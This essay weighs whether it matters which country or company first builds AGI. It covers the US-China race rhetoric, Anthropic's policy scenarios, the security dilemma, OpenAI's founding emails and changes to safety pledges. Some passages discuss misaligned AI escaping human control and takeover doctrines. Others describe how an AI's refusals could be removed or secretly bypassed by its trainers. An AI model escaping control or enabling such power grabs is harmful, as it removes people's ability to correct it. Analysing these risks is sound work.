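# Whether it matters which nation or company builds AGI first

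## What it means to build AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Many people in these companies and in governments believe the future will be much better if a democracy builds AGI before a dictatorship does, or if a company that takes safety seriously builds it before a careless one.

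On 13 September 2026, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He answered that America was leading China and that he wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Reuters report in CP24's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down. Trump thought that winning would help with the risks, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

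His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had gone further on 8 September, at a Breitbart News event in Washington. If China pulled away on AI, he said, "then nothing else would matter", and he indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect it. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, suggests he had in mind Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He also said America could not pause because China would not, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

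Both men were arguing against delay, and neither said what winning would consist of or for whom it would be good. An American president can want America to win for the same reason that a Chinese president wants China to win, in which case they disagree only about who should win. The belief at issue here is the stronger one that people everywhere, including those who live in neither country, have a large stake in which competitor comes first.

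### Terms

The first builder is the country or company whose systems reach AGI first, even if others follow soon. Its lead is how far ahead of its closest competitor it is in capability, measured in time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Most of the dramatic claims about winning are about superintelligence. AGI matters to those claims mainly as the step before superintelligence, because a system that can do the work of skilled AI researchers might quickly build its successor.

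A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whether or not it chooses to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, lists ways people expect advanced AI to confer such an advantage, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and large swarms of autonomous drones.

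Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and it may escape their control. Loss of control occurs if it does escape and no human or human institution can correct or stop the most powerful systems.

Power concentration is the gathering of political, military or economic power by very few people, in any country or company. Lock-in is a state in which a set of rulers, institutions or values cannot change for a very long time. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. A junta can hold all the power in a country and fall within a year, and a set of values could in principle become permanent with millions of people upholding it.

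### Who is at the frontier

At the end of November 2026 the leading developers were American. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites estimates that put Chinese models three to nine months behind. Users ranked the models differently in blind comparisons on the Arena platform. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of the results, Google held the top three places, followed by Meta and Anthropic, and the best Chinese model was 22nd, though Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranked ninth for building web interfaces. The United States also has 74 per cent of the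 world's computing power, according to a White House figure repeated in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). China has more contenders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. So the closest contest for first place is among American companies, although politicians talk about a contest between countries.

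### Four premises

Coming first has no value in itself. For the identity of the first builder to make a large difference to the future, four things have to be true:

1. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
2. The AI does what its owner wants.
3. Rival owners would want different things, or would do different things with the AI.
4. The difference persists.

Whether it matters who builds AGI first depends on how much the leader can do before the others catch up. Suppose an American company reaches AGI in March and a Chinese one in June. If AGI does in those three months roughly what a large new workforce would do, both countries have it by the summer and the order hardly matters. People who think the order does matter usually argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress will depend on how good those systems are, so whoever has the best ones will improve fastest and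 the gap will widen. Amadori and colleagues describe how a small lead could then become insurmountable, and how the leader could use it to build weapons against which nobody else has a defence. On this view, a three-month lead might be enough.

The country that builds AGI first may not gain the most from it, if Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, is right. "AI isn't the moon landing," she says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. In her view, America may lead at the frontier while China gains economic and geopolitical leverage by making capable AI cheap, open and ubiquitous.

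Experts disagree most sharply about the premise that superintelligence can be controlled. Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that its operators will be able to keep it under control. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they think no one is on track to control it, so they expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all the others. Under the dominance doctrine, the winner's identity could matter enormously. Under the extinction doctrine, it matters very little, unless some developers are better than others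 at keeping control. Under the replacement doctrine, it matters about as much as leadership in other important technologies has mattered, which is a good deal, but less than Bessent's "nothing else" implies.

The premise that different owners would use AGI differently is open to question. A democracy and a one-party state surely would differ in some respects, but both would use it to cure diseases and to enrich and arm themselves, and both might decide that nobody else should have it. An owner's actions depend on its circumstances as well as its aims. Governments with opposed ideals may act alike because they face the same pressures, and a supreme court may stop one leader from doing what an equally power-hungry leader does elsewhere.

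The effects of building AGI first could be more or less lasting. Thirty years of tyranny would be terrible for the people who lived under it, even if nothing remained of it afterwards. But the claim that the whole future depends on the winner requires something close to lock-in. The length of the lead does not decide whether that happens, since a first builder could stay ahead for decades and leave little behind. A builder that is ahead for only a few months could use them to shut down every other AI programme by force or threat, which Amadori and colleagues describe as a way to make its position permanent.

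Read literally, Trump's sentence covers only two of the premises, the lead and the control. A Chinese strategist could agree with it, and some seem to. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, insists that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. He too thinks some country could achieve dominance, or at least that it is worth preventing. The disagreement is over whose dominance would be bad, and that argument depends on the other two premises.

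### Rulers and the people who can refuse

Arguments on several sides of this question appeal to the fact that no ruler governs alone. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs generals to pass on the order to clear the streets, soldiers to carry it out, officials to keep collecting taxes, and workers to produce something to tax. All of these people can refuse. Most of them usually don't, but a ruler has to consider what would happen if enough of them did, and this restrains what he orders. In August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, officers of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

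AI could remove a ruler's dependence on people's cooperation one group at a time. Software that reads every message can do the work of informers, whose numbers limited how many people past secret police could watch. AI administrators could run a tax office whose human staff had walked out. Autonomous drones could replace soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives. Once machines produce most of an economy's output, a government can draw its revenue from data centres and automated factories, and a general strike would disrupt little of either production or revenue. The order in which groups become replaceable may matter. AGI covers cognitive work, so analysts and officials would become dispensable first, while soldiers and factory workers would keep their leverage until robots were good enough to replace them.

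All this assumes that the AI obeys the ruler and that nobody has trained it to refuse orders. With a misaligned AI, he would no longer depend on his generals, but he would depend on something worse. Developers could also train an AI to reject illegal orders, as a decent officer would, which would preserve the old limit on his power. But the people who control the training, a far smaller group than an army, could remove the refusal or secretly exempt themselves from it.

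The mechanism is a reason to fear a dictatorship with AGI, since no mutiny or uprising could end it, and an equally good reason to wonder whether a democracy with AGI would stay one, since court rulings and election results also depend on people to act on them. It therefore doesn't favour either side in the dispute over who should win.

### How the idea of a US-China race spread

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned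 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI signed a $249 million deal. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

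A rather different group shaped the current race. Some of the officials and advisers behind the Biden administration's October 2022 chip export controls came from research institutes that worried about catastrophic risk. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release that November, three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Everything else then seemed to depend on beating China to AGI. Amodei argued for keeping chips from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now reportedly managing over $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

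Critics such as Transformer allege that some promoters of the race story are after "government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns", while granting that others sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. The dates and sums make a commercial motive plausible for the contractors. They fit less well with the researchers who wanted export controls, a policy that costs American chipmakers sales. (Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded two of the institutes in that group, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) A contractor can profit from a real danger, so these motives don't show whether the four premises are true. It is more troubling that people have so easily used the race to support opposite policies. Zuckerberg used it to argue against regulation, and the Biden White House used it to justify strict trade controls.

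Sources also disagree about whether China is running the same race. Transformer suggests that the American story gets Chinese priorities wrong, and Lee sees Beijing's focus as spreading AI through the economy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies disagrees, at least about the ambition, saying in the report by MyJoyOnline that China "very much sees it as a race". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November 2026 that a new US-China dialogue on superintelligence would let the two governments compare methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, though he expected the competition to continue.

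The people who most want a lead in AGI have trouble saying how much of one would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people said that America should get further ahead of China so that it could then slow down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was far enough.

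## The case for democracies building AGI first

Anthropic wants the best American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones by 2028. Its policy paper *2028*, released on 14 May 2026, compares two ways the world might look in that year. By then Anthropic expects to see what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that matches Nobel laureates in every field, which is rather more than AGI requires.

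In the first scenario, the US government has tightened its chip controls, American models are one to two years ahead with a growing lead, and most of the world relies on them. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China doesn't have anything similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government has left loopholes in the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese state adopts AI faster than America does, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba offer cheap, slightly inferior AI across the Global South.

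America builds the technology first in both scenarios, so someone who cared only about which country came first would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The paper's announcement mentions China "even overtaking America", but this never happens in the full scenario. A gap of a few months is roughly what exists now, so the paper mainly warns against today's gap persisting until AI is far more powerful. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

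Anthropic thinks chips will decide how large the lead is. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting computers in Southeast Asia, and training models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic wants the government to close the gaps in chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI.

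All three policies would be good for Anthropic's business. They would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its models from imitation and enlarge its market. Jones (2026), of the group Failure-First AI Research, rates the request for export promotion the most clearly self-interested. Anthropic was also preparing to go public by September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. It has sought defence business too, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, mocked the idea that America could win by "spreading our tech stack around the world", which others had used to justify selling chips to China. Four months later Anthropic endorsed spreading American AI everywhere else, a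 position that is consistent with his, though both also serve Anthropic's commercial interests as a buyer of chips and seller of models.

### What the leading country could do

Anthropic's first argument is that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. In its good scenario, countries that want the best AI align themselves with America, which enlarges the market for American models and the group of countries that agree on standards. Developers also decide what their models will refuse to do, so an American model might not help a secret police force that relied on it.

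But a country seems to gain more influence over the rules for a technology by getting it widely used than by inventing it. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. If so, the country whose AI is in most of the world's offices will have more say over norms than the country that reached AGI a few months earlier. Other reasons to care about the first builder's values, such as the hope that open societies are better at correcting their moral mistakes, don't depend on who sets technical standards.

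The argument about repression is stronger. Anthropic warns that AI could replace human enforcers, who might refuse orders. It also points to Xinjiang, where the security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications. Amodei writes that an AI that read billions of conversations could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so. He adds that an AI assistant someone had used for years could gradually persuade them to accept the official view. He thinks something like this may be the default outcome within China.

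If AI-enabled repression is the default, it's unclear how much an American lead would do to prevent it. In Anthropic's good scenario, the Chinese government still gets the capabilities of 2028, but a year or two late. A lasting shortage of chips might help more than the lead, since watching 1.4 billion people takes a great deal of computing power. Anthropic also fears that China will export tools of repression to other autocrats. But in its good scenario, Chinese companies' only foreign market is "a narrow group of autocracies", the governments most likely to want such tools. The argument gives good reason to fear a Chinese Communist Party with very powerful AI, but much less reason to think an American lead would protect the party's victims.

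Anthropic illustrates the effect on military power with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and with the model's help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Had a Chinese company built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. A head start of a few months could matter here, because whoever finds a flaw first can either repair it or exploit it. Repairs also benefit people in other countries, including Firefox users in China. But the contrast is less clear than Anthropic suggests, because an American intelligence agency with early access might also have kept some flaws secret.

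In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a country assigning 10 million AI geniuses to strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, similarly compared a lead of a year or two in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in 1991.

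Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would still let a weaker country deter a stronger one. AI might find ways to locate missile submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A country could also fall to foreign surveillance and propaganda so gradually that a nuclear response would never make sense. He acknowledges that none of this may be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

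In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances are left out of the argument. These are fair questions, because the comparison with the Marines assumes that a country can turn three years of better thinking into the equivalent of several centuries of better equipment, and that equipment has to be manufactured. Anthropic says militaries will field new AI capabilities within weeks, which is plausible for software. Mythos Preview is real evidence about cyberattacks, but there is no comparable evidence for hunting submarines or building drone armies.

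### Using a lead to make AI safe

The claim that a lead gives its holder time to be careful may be the most attractive part of the case, because it appeals to people who dislike races. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei argued that if America and China are level, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and anyone who proposes safety legislation hears that China will overtake America. He thinks that objection is correct. But if America is two years ahead, he said, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still come first. America could try to gain that lead by working faster, but that would leave less time for care, so he prefers to slow China down by withholding chips.

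Aschenbrenner had made the same argument the year before, saying that a two-year lead might leave a margin for safety but a two-month lead would not. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argued in 2026 for building a lead and then using it for safety.

By September 2026, Amodei was asking for more than six months of extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make misaligned AI less likely. If America alone slowed down by that much, it would use up a lead of one to two years, and its current lead is less than a year. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and the last step of his plan is coordination with authoritarian governments.

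This calculation may be a little too pessimistic. If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, as Anthropic claims, slower progress in America would slow them too, and America's lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Greater dependence would also make them less likely to overtake America, so there would be less reason to fear a slowdown. Much safety work doesn't require a long delay anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, which leaves plenty of room for testing and safeguards.

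Even with a lead over China, American companies would still compete with each other. Amodei answers that one law can bind every company in a country, whereas no authority can bind both America and China. The benefit of a lead therefore depends on a law that Congress hasn't passed. In January he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and "judicious regulation". America already leads by some months, and Trump wants to keep that lead rather than use it to slow down. He or a successor might use a larger lead differently, but the evidence so far suggests that politicians would try to preserve it.

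Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety are most promising when America is far ahead, because America can then offer or withhold more. But a large lead did not secure an agreement in 1946, when America was the only country with atomic bombs and Bernard Baruch presented its plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to submit to inspections and give up its own programme while America kept its bombs until the system was working. A country that is far behind has reason both to want an agreement and to suspect that the agreement will keep it behind.

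### Leading, dominating and preventing domination

People who make this case often move between three claims: that authoritarian states should not dominate the world through AI, that democracies should be ahead, and that democracies should dominate. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

The easiest claim to defend is that authoritarian states should not dominate. It requires only that dominance is possible and that it would be bad for most people if an unaccountable government achieved it. A Brazilian who wants neither America nor China to be supreme can agree. Either a stable balance between the two or a treaty under which nobody built superintelligence would satisfy her.

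Anyone arguing that democracies should lead also has to show that a tie would be worse. Amodei thinks it would be, because a close race leaves no time for safety. He also thinks a tie may be impossible to maintain, if AI that builds its own successors gives whoever is slightly ahead a runaway advantage. One could add that governments know too little about each other's secret programmes to aim for a tie, and that a country trying to stay exactly level could easily fall behind.

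The claim that democracies should dominate, rather than just lead, requires much more to be true. Democracies' AI has to obey them, they have to stay democratic and use their power with restraint, and their rivals must not attack before the dominance is complete. Amodei comes close to this claim when he writes that a coalition of democracies with "predominance" in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But in the same essay he ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors whose misuse of AI he fears, and he wants to arm them "carefully and within limits". Anthropic calls for a lead in most of its paper, but in its good scenario America has an "overwhelming AI advantage".

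Some people want democracies to build AGI first because they expect a small lead to grow into an enormous one. If they are right, the leading country will soon be dominant, whether or not it set out to be, so they have to defend dominance by democracies and everything that requires, not just a lead. If progress is steadier, a lead can stay modest, but a tie is also less dangerous. The repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence that the Chinese Communist Party should not have such power, but it gives no reason to trust anyone else with it.

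### Repression at home and aggression abroad

A government can be brutal to its own citizens and still leave other countries alone. Critics of Amodei emphasize this, and he helps their case by saying that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese AI. Recent history doesn't suggest that democracies are more peaceful than other states towards non-democracies. China fought its last large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. The United States has since invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq. But Beijing refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force, and Anthropic says that China hacks governments and companies around the world.

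Defenders of the case can reply that this record shows how the two governments behave when others can retaliate, while the fear is about a world in which nobody can. The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only America had atomic weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, even though some prominent people urged it to threaten war. This is weak evidence in favour of democracies, because America had few bombs at first and its public was tired of fighting. China has never had a comparable advantage in modern times, so nobody knows what it would do with one.

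Amodei also replies that even if several powers balanced each other, the world could split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and people without powerful AI would find it very hard to overthrow rulers who had it. About a sixth of humanity lives in China, so if its government became impossible to remove, that would be a catastrophe even if it never invaded another country.

This seems right, but it supports a different conclusion from the one Amodei needs. The harm he describes would occur whenever the Chinese government obtained sufficiently powerful AI, even if democracies got it first. To prevent it, democracies would have to keep such AI out of China indefinitely or force the government to limit its use, and either would require close to dominance. The danger of conquest, by contrast, is a reason for democracies to stay ahead or at least level, but that argument depends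 on guesses about Chinese intentions.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours arm too because they can't be sure it won't attack, and everyone ends up less safe. A lead in AI clearly creates this dilemma. Amodei says that a country facing a rival's military "country of geniuses" without one of its own would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. A Chinese general who believes him will conclude that China can't let itself end up in that position.

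Amodei's essays would give the general more reasons to worry. In January, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also described a stronger version of his position, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. These are plans to weaken and perhaps end a government, and the Communist Party can hardly regard them as defensive.

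Some people in China seem to see the lead this way. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by comparing his country to a man sharpening swords while his opponent mounts a Gatling gun. The company presents this as proof that America has an opportunity, but the analyst also sounds alarmed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who says that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu says he keeps working on AI that may soon replace him because other companies would build it anyway.

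The more decisive a lead in AI would be, the stronger the case for seeking one, but the greater the danger that a rival will go to extremes to prevent it. If a lead brings only modest advantages, China has little reason to take desperate measures, but America also has less to gain. If a lead is decisive, China might sabotage data centres, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before it is too late.

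One reply is that China is already racing. Beijing started its main programmes for chip independence years before the export controls, as Anthropic points out, so American restraint would not have prevented the competition. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the whole race on America, but it doesn't show that the competition would be just as fierce whatever America did. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi supports the export controls but still thinks that aggressively adversarial rhetoric about China makes good outcomes less likely.

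In the June essay, Amodei gives a more constructive reply by proposing a coalition that would begin with democracies, share chips and the benefits of AI among its members, and admit less friendly countries that met its standards. He hopes the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which he believes is what China's rulers want AI for. China's rulers would probably see the offer as a demand to surrender some of their hold on power.

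Aschenbrenner proposed a different bargain. Once America was clearly going to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on its own programme. This deals with the security dilemma more directly than Amodei's coalition does, but it would leave the Chinese government free to go on repressing its people. The Chinese Communist Party would also have to believe the promise. Nobody could force an all-powerful America to keep it, and the president who made it would eventually leave office.

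## The case for a safety-focused company building AGI first

Even if America had a large lead, someone would have to decide how much to test its most advanced AI and when to release it. If no law governs those decisions, the head of the leading company makes them. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they expected to make such decisions better than their competitors would.

Proponents argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. The companies at the frontier decide how much to spend on making it safe, other developers copy their practices, and governments ask for their advice. Proponents therefore think it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It also admits there that a wiser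 and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

Anthropic gives the fullest defence in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it argues that safety researchers need to work on the largest models. Some dangers might appear only when systems come close to human ability. Some supervision methods work only with capable models, including debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. If advanced AI turns out to be too dangerous to build, somebody will need strong evidence of that, which Anthropic expects to find only by using large models. The company also thinks that paying for access to another company's models isn't enough, because some of this research requires developing the models in-house.

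These arguments support being near the frontier, but not necessarily being first. A company six months behind could study most of the same dangers. Anthropic once gave up a chance to be first to market. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the best public models had come closer to matching it.

The case for being first depends on whether the leader pulls away from its rivals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). If he is right, a careful company in second place could soon be irrelevant. The company that first reaches a dangerous capability can also restrict access while others prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.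 If several companies stay close together, being first matters less, and the careful company's influence depends on whether the others follow its example.

Competitors sometimes follow a safety-focused company's lead. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman would probably not have made that pledge in response to a safety institute that built no AI.

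How much this matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic describes three possibilities. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, the stakes of anything Anthropic does are "much lower", because catastrophic accidents are unlikely whoever builds advanced AI. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn people. One developer's care can make the difference between success and catastrophe only in the intermediate case, where safety is achievable but takes a great deal of work, and Anthropic has bet mainly on this case.

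### From Google's rival to Anthropic's

OpenAI's founders had made nearly the same argument years earlier. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before, when it was the most prominent company working towards AGI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

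Musk testified when the suit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports his claim that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had helped inspire OpenAI by not caring enough about AI safety. He said Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk wanted a nonprofit with open-source technology as a counterweight. OpenAI's lawyer described Musk as less cautious, saying he visited every few weeks and sometimes yelled at people for not moving fast enough.

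By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and that they would need a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected in an email that September. They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had assured them that his control would diminish quickly as new directors joined, but they doubted that he would give it up once AGI was near.

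In the same email, sent less than two years after OpenAI's launch, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement either. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. OpenAI's founders were by then almost as worried about one another as about Google. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to discredit Musk's lawsuit, so the selection is partisan, but this part is unflattering to Altman, who now runs the company.

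In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman answered with a plan to expand to 900 people by the end of 2020. He also wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He added that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race to build AGI.

OpenAI made this attitude official in its Charter that April. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise responds directly to the worry that safety is a pretext for winning, since a developer that mainly wanted AGI to be safe should be glad to help a careful competitor finish.

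But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor qualifies, and it has never invoked the promise. Seven of its leaders left to form Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), which fits the Charter's description about as well as any company does. The two now compete for customers, staff and investors. They came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had just fired Altman and asked Amodei about a merger, which he declined.

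### One more competitor

An obvious objection is that every group that considers itself the responsible one adds another competitor. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI to build AI with more emphasis on safety. Musk then started xAI in 2023. The judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. Two important witnesses had also started AI companies, Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, with Thinking Machines Lab.

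More competitors make it harder for each to be careful. Anthropic makes a similar argument about a close race with China, but Anthropic and OpenAI probably put more pressure on each other, because they are closer in ability and sell to the same customers. Russell told the court that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

Some of the people most worried about AI helped show others how to build it, which weakens the premise that powerful AI was coming anyway. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019, showing that larger models trained with more computing power become predictably better. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. This work gave investors a good reason to fund AI development. Without it, powerful AI might still have come, but perhaps years later.

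In his note *Anthropic*, Matuschak complains that the company's statement of its core views never discusses anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to speed up. He also asks why other developers would pay attention to its safety work. Some did copy its policies, but he was right about the incentives. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released Claude 3 Opus and others that pushed the frontier forward. Anthropic did write in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress, but by November 2026 it had the highest-scoring model on a leading index.

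Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have raced without it. The events of 2022 support this argument. Anthropic held Claude back, but the rush began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to OpenAI and Google, many of its researchers would follow, and frontier AI would advance at about the same pace, with one fewer cautious company developing it.

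This reply works much better for one company than for all of them together. OpenAI, which set off the rush in 2022, was created because its founders had reasoned the same way about Google. Each newcomer can truthfully say that the race would have been much the same without it, but together they change it a great deal. So the objection persuasively explains how the race became so crowded, but is a weak reason for Anthropic to leave now. Whether Anthropic does more good by staying depends on how differently it behaves when caution is expensive.

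### Conduct under pressure

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge in favor of safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

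The change is consistent with the reason for founding Anthropic. If a careful company should be at the frontier because AI is coming anyway, it shouldn't drop out by pausing alone. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any compromise a company thought necessary to keep up. The old pledge was valuable because it applied even when a competitor was close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new policy also fits poorly with Anthropic's 2023 statement that if safety proved nearly impossible, the right course might include halting AI progress, and that it should always act as though safety might be that hard unless it had enough evidence to the contrary.

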